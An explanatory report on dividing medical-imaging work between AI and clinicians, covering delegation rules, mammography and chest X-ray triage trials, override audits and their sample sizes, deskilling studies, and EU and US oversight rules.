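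Radiologists reading every case without AI took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to about 12 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The most accurate delegation rule made fewer errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. This calculation uses follow-up decisions instead of probability estimates, so harmless differences in probability no longer count in the AI's favour.

Radiologists who reasoned ideally would use the AI as an assistant far more often. With *m* at $10,000, they would decide 79% of cases themselves after seeing the AI's reading, and would leave the other 21% to the AI only because they would have agreed with it anyway. The two results differ because real radiologists make mistakes when they combine the AI's evidence with their own, so a hospital whose radiologists learned to make fewer would need a new rule for assigning cases.

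The analysis also considers one disease at a time, although a chest X-ray can show many. If the rule assigns the lungs to the AI and the heart to a radiologist, the radiologist still has to open the X-ray, so the hospital saves little. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits each review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and uses human effort selectively. Dividing work this finely makes more sense when each aspect takes separate work.

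The rule is unreliable for AI probabilities above 80%, which few patients had. It also assumes radiologists would read the cases they receive the same way as before the sorting.

### Learning when to hand a case over

Software can learn which cases to pass to a person, an approach called learning to defer. In the method that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020, the software trains on past cases that include both the correct answer and an expert's decision. It either answers or defers, and the training rewards it for deferring when the expert was right. The software can therefore specialize in cases that the expert finds difficult. It can also use the image itself to decide whether to defer, whereas a rule based on the AI's probability treats all scans with a 40% probability alike.

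CoDoC, a system from Google researchers published in 2023, works with an AI that a hospital already has. It needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer for a set of past cases. It uses these to learn at which scores to rely on the AI and at which to rely on the clinician.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky object that methods of this kind treat people's accuracy as fixed, when it may depend on which cases they receive and what they know about them. Their own method, which they tested in the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, works as follows:

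1. Adjust the AI's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.
2. Show people these probabilities and record how often they are right at each level.
3. Compare this with the AI alone. At a probability of 90% or 10% it is right 90% of the time, and at 50% it is right half the time.
4. Leave the AI to decide wherever it does better, and give people the rest.
5. Use the same curve to predict arrangements that nobody has tried. If people know only that 57% of a batch is true, their accuracy should match the curve at 57%.

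The curve of people's accuracy is the "sufficient statistic" of the paper's subtitle, meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. The researchers then tested their predictions on 2,000 new people:

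| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always, seeing one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People always, seeing the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

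The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so sorting the cases beat both the AI alone and people who decided every case with its help. Once the cases were sorted, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference. Radiologists did better when they didn't see the AI's probability in cases where it was uncertain, but in both experiments the best rule was to accept most of the AI's confident answers unchanged.

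The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, regardless of how the designer arrives at it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The fact-checkers could search the web, unlike the AI, and their unaided judgements correlated only weakly with its probabilities. A radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, so the method needs a separate test on scans before a hospital relies on it.

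Any delegation rule also goes out of date as the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced the 2024 model in their experiment. The best rule would still send some statements to people but would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

Screening programmes use simpler rules. In MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still made every decision about recall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for about 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading:

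| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly succeeded. This is good evidence that a programme can drop the second radiologist for most women without a large increase in missed cancers.

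The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Going by the published percentages, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers should have fallen by about 75, and even the most favourable end of the range is a fall of only about 33. So many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or never. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is more encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively. The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the AI's marks.

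Using one reader instead of two for every woman would halve the number of readings. To save more, a programme has to leave some mammograms unread by any radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish trial of this approach, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and published in *Nature Medicine*. The AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its support. All 31,301 women also had an ordinary double reading, so nobody depended on the AI alone.

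The AI arrangement found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary reading. It left about two-thirds of the examinations unread, and recalls rose by nearly 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. No cancers are found by leaving mammograms unread, so the gain must come from how the radiologists read the remaining third. A programme could keep that benefit and still have someone read the rest, if it thought that was worth the cost.

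*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations that helps to estimate that cost. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI considered high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, then for every 6,200 women or so, radiologists would do about 8,600 fewer readings and miss one cancer. At $10 each, those readings cost roughly $86,000 for each additional cancer found.

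This is the break-even value of *m*, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a missed cancer is worse than that. Some, but not all, of the missed cancers would be found at the next round without much harm. The radiologists might also find more cancers by spending the time elsewhere. Reading time matters much more in screening than in a hospital, because almost everyone who attends is healthy.

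Researchers don't always set the threshold by weighing these consequences. A 2023 simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues, included in the review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière, cleared every examination that scored 3 or below because this would remove about half of all examinations. This approach fixes the share of examinations to be cleared, regardless of how many cancers are missed.

Vara, which recently gained European certification for autonomous reports on normal screening mammograms, calls its approach "decision referral" (Vara, 2026). The software assesses the cases it is very confident about and leaves harder ones to a radiologist, with a "safety net" meant to prevent missed cancers. Certification allows the company to sell such a product, but it doesn't show that any screening programme has stopped having radiologists read low-risk mammograms.

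### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Autonomous reading has been on the market longer for chest X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, received the first European certification for autonomously reporting X-rays with no abnormality. UK law still requires a person to sign the report.

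Studies of such software have found sensitivities above 99% with thresholds set for autonomous use. The price is a specificity of only 28% to 67%, so the AI leaves many normal X-rays for radiologists to read. The benefit depends on how many patients are ill:

| 1,000 chest X-rays | Normal ones the AI clears | Abnormal ones it clears by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 abnormal | 140 to 335 | up to 5 |
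| 100 abnormal | 252 to 603 | up to 1 |

The same software saves more work and makes fewer dangerous mistakes where disease is rarer. According to RSNA, only 28% of the patients in the Danish test described earlier had normal X-rays, which partly explains why the AI could clear so few. In preventive X-rays, the share with disease ranges from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

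The saving also depends on what counts as normal, and Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition. A strict definition excludes X-rays that show even old or harmless changes, which many elderly patients have. If the definition allows minor findings, the AI can clear more X-rays, but someone has to decide in advance which findings are minor.

A clinic in Singapore uses AI to decide which X-rays radiologists read first, but radiologists still read all of them. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, they report the X-rays the AI flags as abnormal on the same day and the rest by the following day. Meanwhile, the patient's own doctor can look at an X-ray the AI didn't flag and act on it, or ask for an early report if unsure. This shortens waits but doesn't save radiologists any time, and an AI mistake usually causes a day's delay rather than a missed diagnosis.

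### How sorting can go wrong

Delegation relies on the AI's probabilities even more than assisted reading does, because nobody looks at the cases the AI keeps. In the invented example, suppose that 15% of the patients whom the AI rates at 5% actually have the disease. The AI alone would then cost $150 per case instead of $50, but the hospital would keep leaving those patients to the AI. A hospital can correct the probabilities using its own cases, provided it keeps finding out the true diagnoses of some patients whose scans no radiologist reads. It also needs to check groups of patients separately, because probabilities that are accurate overall can be too high for one group and too low for another. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found AI less sensitive in patients from ethnic minorities.

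Clinicians can also draw conclusions from the sorting itself. A radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the obviously normal X-rays has reason to be more suspicious of the next one, even without seeing the AI's reading of it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how much this could matter in their fact-checking experiment. They considered an AI that accepts every statement it gives more than a 58% chance of being true and sends people the rest without its probabilities. Based on people's accuracy on such statements before any sorting, they would be right 61.2% of the time. If they also knew what share of the remaining statements was true, their predicted accuracy rose to 65.3%. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, but the example shows how a rule based on past performance can underestimate people's accuracy after sorting and so send them too few cases.

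The sorting could also make radiologists worse at reading scans. They may become too suspicious, since readers tend to report more disease when they expect more of it. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that reading only difficult cases will tire them. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in, which would save less time. The remaining cases probably also take longer to read, so an estimate of reading time based on an ordinary mix of patients would be too low.

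The hardest errors to include in the formula are the ones nobody measured, such as a missed rare disease that isn't on the AI's list of conditions. A radiologist who opened the X-ray to check for pneumonia might have noticed it. A few hundred test cases will contain hardly any such patients, so the estimate of the AI's error will be too low. Software that clears only X-rays with no abnormality of any kind reduces this risk.

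A patient may need more tests even when the AI correctly reads an X-ray as normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan although the chest X-ray shows nothing. A hospital could send such patients to a radiologist because of their symptoms, whatever the AI's probability. In Nash and colleagues' proposed workflow, the treating doctor can also ask a radiologist to review an X-ray that the AI has reported.

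## Designing and auditing the review step

A hospital that has clinicians review some AI readings also has to choose when they see the readings, how the readings are displayed and what it takes to reject one. Researchers have tested some of these choices on clinicians, but others have only been proposed.

### AI first or clinician first

Showing the AI reading at the start may steer the clinician towards it. Asking for the clinician's own reading first avoids that, but people who have committed to an answer may not want to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI reading with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI reading, and could then revise them.

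The eight readers who answered before seeing the AI's reading changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterward, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the group that saw the AI's reading from the start. Almost all of that gap came from non-urgent findings.

The order made little difference to accuracy, which was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The AI alone scored 94%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

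*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's reading first. It reported two experiments with a simulated AI, one with 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and one with 44 cardiologists and trainees reading heart tracings. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial on written cases, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first had a small overall advantage that could be due to chance, but they scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

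| Study | What it measured | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Cabitza and colleagues | Accuracy | Higher | Lower |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Pesapane's mammography experiment, in AuntMinnieEurope | Followed a deliberately wrong AI reading | 36.1% | 33.9% |

These results slightly favour showing the AI reading first, at least when the AI is good. Having clinicians read the scan first gave them little protection from bad advice in Pesapane's experiment, although such protection is the usual argument for that order.

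It is also unclear whether clinicians read faster when they see the AI's marks from the start or only after an independent reading. A 2026 meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, estimates that checking the marks after an independent reading adds about 78 seconds per case, while seeing them from the start saves 11 seconds, but chance could explain both figures. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order, though those who read the images first found the AI useful for 17% of them, compared with 36% in the group that saw the AI's output first.

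The best reason to ask for the clinician's reading before showing the AI's is that doing so leaves a record for an audit. A hospital needs that record only for a sample of cases, so it can show the AI's reading first in the rest.

### Scores, flags and heat maps

The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or more. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings rated 55% to 59% and 48% of those rated 60% to 65%. In the other group, they reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence differed little between the two ranges, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump.

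A flag can therefore change decisions even when the clinician can see the number behind it. A hospital that shows flags should set the threshold at the score where it wants clinicians to look harder, and display that threshold beside the scan's score. The radiologists looking for obstructed bowels dismissed correct alarms, possibly because they did not know the threshold. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the way researchers presented the AI's output also affected how often optometrists agreed with it.

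The evidence on explanations is contradictory and not easy to apply to a hospital. In Pesapane's experiment, heat maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong AI readings, but Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations had no effect or reduced accuracy.

The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment always saw the heat maps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so some of the improvement could be practice. The researchers also created the wrong readings by altering the AI's recommendations. If the heat maps still came from the unaltered AI, they may have contradicted the false recommendations, which would not happen when the AI makes its own mistake. In the heart-tracing experiment, the researchers deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not quite relevant, so they were testing a poor explainer.

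*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies outside medicine, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task. The same may hold for scans. A box around a suspected fracture meets that condition because the radiologist can look at the spot, but a coloured overlay across half a lung probably doesn't.

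Marks on the image may help other clinicians more than they help radiologists. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for physicians who are not radiologists, but they saw only correct advice, so the experiment can't show whether marks also make wrong advice more convincing.

### Telling the clinician when the AI is unsure

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became less accurate when they saw an uncertain AI probability, which suggests hiding such readings or labelling them as unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a labelling system from researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and elsewhere. It tells radiologists whether the AI's reading of a mammogram is reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and recommends that they rely on their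 own judgement when it is uncertain.

Radiologists' sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI and 95% with the labels (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity and AUC did not change significantly. This very large gain in sensitivity should be treated with caution until a bigger study repeats it, as the researchers recommend. The mix of cases was also unlike screening, since about a third of the women whom radiologists cleared without AI had cancer.

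*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) reports on a Dutch study that simulated leaving mammograms to the AI when it was certain and to radiologists when it was not. This cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recalls or cancer detection. But the radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms that the AI was unsure about. "Rely on your own judgement" may still be the best advice for a radiologist reading one of these, but the time saved elsewhere would be better spent on having a second radiologist read it too.

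### Earlier scans and training

Reviewers in breast screening often dismiss an AI alarm because an earlier mammogram looks the same. If the AI also analyzed that mammogram, its alarm would already take the comparison into account, and reviewers would have less reason to dismiss it. No reader study seems to have tested how giving earlier scans to both the AI and the clinician affects overrides. A simple experiment would have the same clinicians review alarms from two versions of the AI, one with earlier scans and one without.

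Researchers have tried training readers, but mostly without a comparison group. In the NHS arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, every reader received training from the AI developer, so the effect of the training is unknown.

Simply encouraging a different attitude to AI may have little effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, gave four groups different messages about AI before they started and found no significant difference between the groups. The prostate radiologists saw figures on their own accuracy and the AI's but still made more harmful overrides than beneficial ones.

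Feedback on each override is more promising, because it could show radiologists which kinds of AI alarm they wrongly dismiss. Pesapane recommends teaching based on disagreements between radiologists and AI, but this is still a proposal. A hospital that tries it should include the overrides that proved correct, because a radiologist who hears only about missed cancers will learn to accept every alarm.

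### A second look before a dismissal

Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a colleague's opinion, before they reject a confident AI reading on an urgent finding. They did not test either idea, but the veterinary radiologists in their study seldom wanted a second opinion when they rejected a finding the AI had flagged (1% to 2% of the time). They wanted one more often about a finding they had seen and the AI had not flagged (11% of the time in the AI-first group and 6% in the other).

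The rule would be more useful where dismissed alarms are more often right. In Budapest, the AI flagged 88 cases that radiologists had reported as negative, and 57 of them were fractures. A second look at one case in 13 could have found up to 57 missed fractures, though several were probably in patients whose radiologist had already reported another fracture. In Moscow, only about one in 25 dismissed alarms was a real haemorrhage, so second looks would have helped much less often.

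The second reader also has to be able to recognise the disease. The London arbitration panels, which were a form of second opinion, showed no sign of being able to recognise subtle cancers. Second readers who know that a colleague has dismissed the AI's alarm may simply agree, so it would be better not to tell them.

Requiring a written reason takes less work, and it would at least show an auditor whether the clinician had information that the AI lacked. It may not improve the decision. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three ways of making people stop and think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. But those methods were meant to stop people from following AI too readily. It is not yet known whether requiring a written reason stops clinicians from rejecting AI too readily.

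### What to record

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) is a good example of the record an audit needs, although its AI analysed patients' voices instead of scans. Clinicians assessed each patient without AI and later with it, and the researchers counted how often they changed between right and wrong:

| AI reading | Assessments | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
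|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 536 | 94 | 15 |
| Wrong | 264 | 5 | 28 |

The clinicians gained 56 correct assessments overall. In the 15 cases in the top right, clinicians gave up a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it. Most of these changes must be ordinary variation between one reading and the next, so a few changes prove nothing.

A hospital could collect similar data during normal work:

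1. For every case, record the AI reading, the software version and threshold, whether the clinician opened the AI reading, and the final decision. In a random tenth of cases, hide the AI reading until the clinician has recorded a first reading.
2. Find out what happened to the patients in every case where the final decision differed from the AI reading. Biopsies, later scans and cancer registries can all help. In screening, follow-up has to last at least until the next round.
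3. Have an expert re-read a random sample of all cases, mixed with the disputed ones. The expert should have the clinical information and earlier scans that the clinician had, but should not know the AI reading, the report or which cases were in dispute.
4. Count harmful and beneficial overrides, separately for patients with and without the disease. Then break the counts down by reader, scanner and disease.
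5. Decide before looking at the results how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case, and what result would change the rule.

The random sample in step 3 catches mistakes that don't show up as disagreements, such as a cancer that both the clinician and the AI missed. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if an expert re-reads 300 cases and finds no shared mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

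Re-reading blind matters because experts who know the earlier opinions tend to be drawn towards them, as may have happened in Moscow.

### How many cases an audit needs

Only disagreements affect the comparison between the clinician and the AI, so they determine the sample size. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of them. The number needed to show that *p* differs from one half is

Disagreements = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

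The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the AI is right in 55% of disagreements, the required sample is about 780 disagreements.

How many cases this takes depends on how often clinicians and AI disagree. In Budapest they disagreed in 12.6% of cases. The disagreement rate was only about 4.3% for the pulmonary embolism AI that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, as implied by the agreement rates and the share of scans with a positive diagnosis.

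| AI right in | Disagreements needed | Cases, at 12.6% disagreement | Cases, at 4.3% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 6,200 | 18,200 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 70% | 47 | 370 | 1,100 |

A split of 55 to 45 over 6,200 cases would mean that letting clinicians make the final decision caused about 78 more errors than it prevented, or roughly one extra error in every 80 cases. A hospital that cares only about larger effects can audit far fewer cases.

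This calculation treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Weighting them differently can greatly change the sample size needed. In Budapest, the AI was right in 76 of 144 disagreements, or 53%. If that were the true rate, it would take about 20,000 cases to show that the AI was right more often than the radiologists. But if a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a missed fracture, about 2,800 cases would be enough to show net harm, because fewer false alarms would no longer cancel out most of the missed fractures. A hospital that chose the weight after seeing the results could pick whichever answer it preferred.

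The figures also assume that the cases are independent. Counting each patient once removes some of the dependence. The rest comes from readers, since one radiologist who rejects everything can dominate the results. If 780 disagreements come from 16 radiologists, and the outcomes of each radiologist's disagreements are even slightly correlated (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), the hospital needs nearly twice as many disagreements to apply the result to other radiologists. It doesn't need the extra cases to judge how those 16 performed as a group.

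Results for individual radiologists will be much less certain. With 50 disagreements, the margin of error on one radiologist's share of correct decisions is about 14 percentage points either way. A hospital that tests 20 equally good radiologists separately should expect one of them to look significantly better or worse than average by chance. These individual results are useful for finding cases to discuss and spotting extreme patterns, but they are a poor basis for ranking radiologists. Results for individual scanners and rare diseases call for the same caution, and several hospitals may have to pool their data to study them.

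For each common type of case, the hospital might calculate the net effect of giving clinicians the final decision, with its 95% interval. If the whole interval is below zero, clinicians would need a colleague's agreement to dismiss a confident AI alarm in that type of case. If it is above zero, they would keep the final decision. If it includes zero, the audit would continue to a second date, also set in advance, because checking every month and stopping at the first striking result would produce many false conclusions. The hospital would restart the count after changing the software version, threshold or scanner, because the old results may no longer apply.

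A hospital should catch some problems before it has collected 780 disagreements. If the AI flags twice as many patients as it did the month before, something has probably gone wrong with the software, the scanner or the threshold, and the hospital can find out within days.

### Will the reviewer still be good enough?

An audit measures only clinicians' current performance. If they get worse at reading scans because the AI does much of the searching, they will catch fewer of its mistakes and be less able to read scans without it when it breaks down.

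The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all of them without AI.

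The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

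Critics raised other possible explanations for the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients before and after differed, that it is unclear whether patients were examined without AI at random, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The study also had no comparison with centres that never had AI, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have caused some of the fall. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating.

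A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
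| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI were clearly different from those before it. The data don't rule out a small loss of skill, but they are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

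Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that uses AI every day, because if the AI failed unexpectedly, the hospital's clinicians would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Training with AI from the start may not be harmful. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those who trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

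Direct evidence that radiologists lose skill from using AI is lacking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of lost skill across medicine and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. The experiments in which radiologists followed a wrong AI reading don't provide such evidence, because they measured decisions made with AI on the screen, not how well radiologists read after months of using it.

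In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The random tenth of cases in which clinicians read first would provide some of this practice and some of the data for the audits, but clinicians may read less carefully when they know the AI reading is about to appear than they would with the AI switched off.

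To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of skill that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a hospital using this method needs about 690 diseased cases from before the decline and 690 from after it. A trauma service like the one in Budapest, with nearly 570 fractures a month, would collect 690 in about a year from a tenth of its cases. A breast screening service that finds six cancers per 1,000 women would need 115,000 first readings for each period. It would do better to give its readers a yearly test with a high proportion of cancers, using new cases of similar difficulty each time. Readers behave differently in a test, but a decline from one year to the next would still be a warning.

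## Writing a human-oversight requirement

People often confuse a rule that clinicians must be able to reject AI readings with a rule that a clinician must review every AI reading. If an audit shows that overrides do more harm than good in some type of case, a hospital can leave those scans to the AI alone only under the first rule.

### What European law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies most AI that reads scans as high-risk. *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

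The article doesn't require anyone to check each AI reading of a scan. It requires checks of individual results only when software identifies people remotely, for example from faces in a crowd. Two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of giving the AI too little weight, which radiologists seem to have made in the chest X-ray experiment. A hospital that based its training on this wording would warn every radiologist against trusting the AI, including those who already reject too many correct readings. But the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, including risks to health. A review step whose main effect is more missed cancers seems to conflict with that aim, though courts have had no chance to rule on this.

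Hospitals have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. Six months is far too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found for years. The logs need not show what the clinician decided, so a hospital that wants to study its overrides has to record more than the law requires.

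None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. A company that has already sold a model by then can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

The duties may also shrink before they take effect. The same regulation requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit certain requirements because a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The Commission can limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26. It has separately proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for AI devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. The European Parliament was due to vote on revised device rules in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación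 de los reglamentos* (2026). When Parliament considered a similar change in March, the campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. A hospital writing a rule now should justify it with reasons that would hold even if Article 14 changed.

### What American rules require

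In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical advice software from medical device rules, provided clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. Scan-reading AI can't qualify, because software that analyses a medical image remains a device, according to the FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt imaging AI from FDA regulation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), give the example of software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, which the radiologist then finalises. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on that software, but would regulate it if it analysed the image itself.

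The FDA doesn't require a human reviewer for every product either, but authorises each one for a stated use. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)* describes the mammography software Transpara as an aid for physicians to use while reading mammograms, with a label that warns against basing decisions about a patient solely on its analysis. But in 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

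California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers, not radiology departments. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so the law requires a human decision only to guard against wrongly restricting care, the mistake legislators feared more.

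| Rule | Must a clinician be able to overrule the AI? | Must a clinician review every case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for scan-reading AI from August 2028 | Someone must, though not necessarily a clinician | No |
| FDA authorisation of Transpara | Yes | Yes, because it only assists a physician's reading |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Not as part of the reading | No |
| California's law on insurers | Yes, before a refusal | Only if the insurer refuses, delays or changes care |
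| England's breast screening guidance | Yes | Yes, two people read every mammogram |

If a screening service copied California's approach and was most worried about missing cancers, it would let the AI recall women on its own but not clear them. That would save almost no work, because nearly all mammograms are normal. Vara's newly certified software instead clears normal mammograms on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists.

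Vara presents its monitoring system as the human oversight that the AI Act requires. Vara says the system tracks each site's threshold, equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these leave set limits. This is a sensible way to catch a malfunction, but it is less clear whether it would satisfy Article 14. A radiologist could in principle overrule the AI on any mammogram, but would have no reason to do so for a particular one that nobody has looked at. Still, the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so Vara can argue that its monitoring is enough.

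As The Next Web points out, Vara's main published study tested radiologists reading mammograms with AI support, and did not test what happens when no radiologist reads them.

### Do reviewers have the ability that the rules assume?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies expect them to. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can defend the algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

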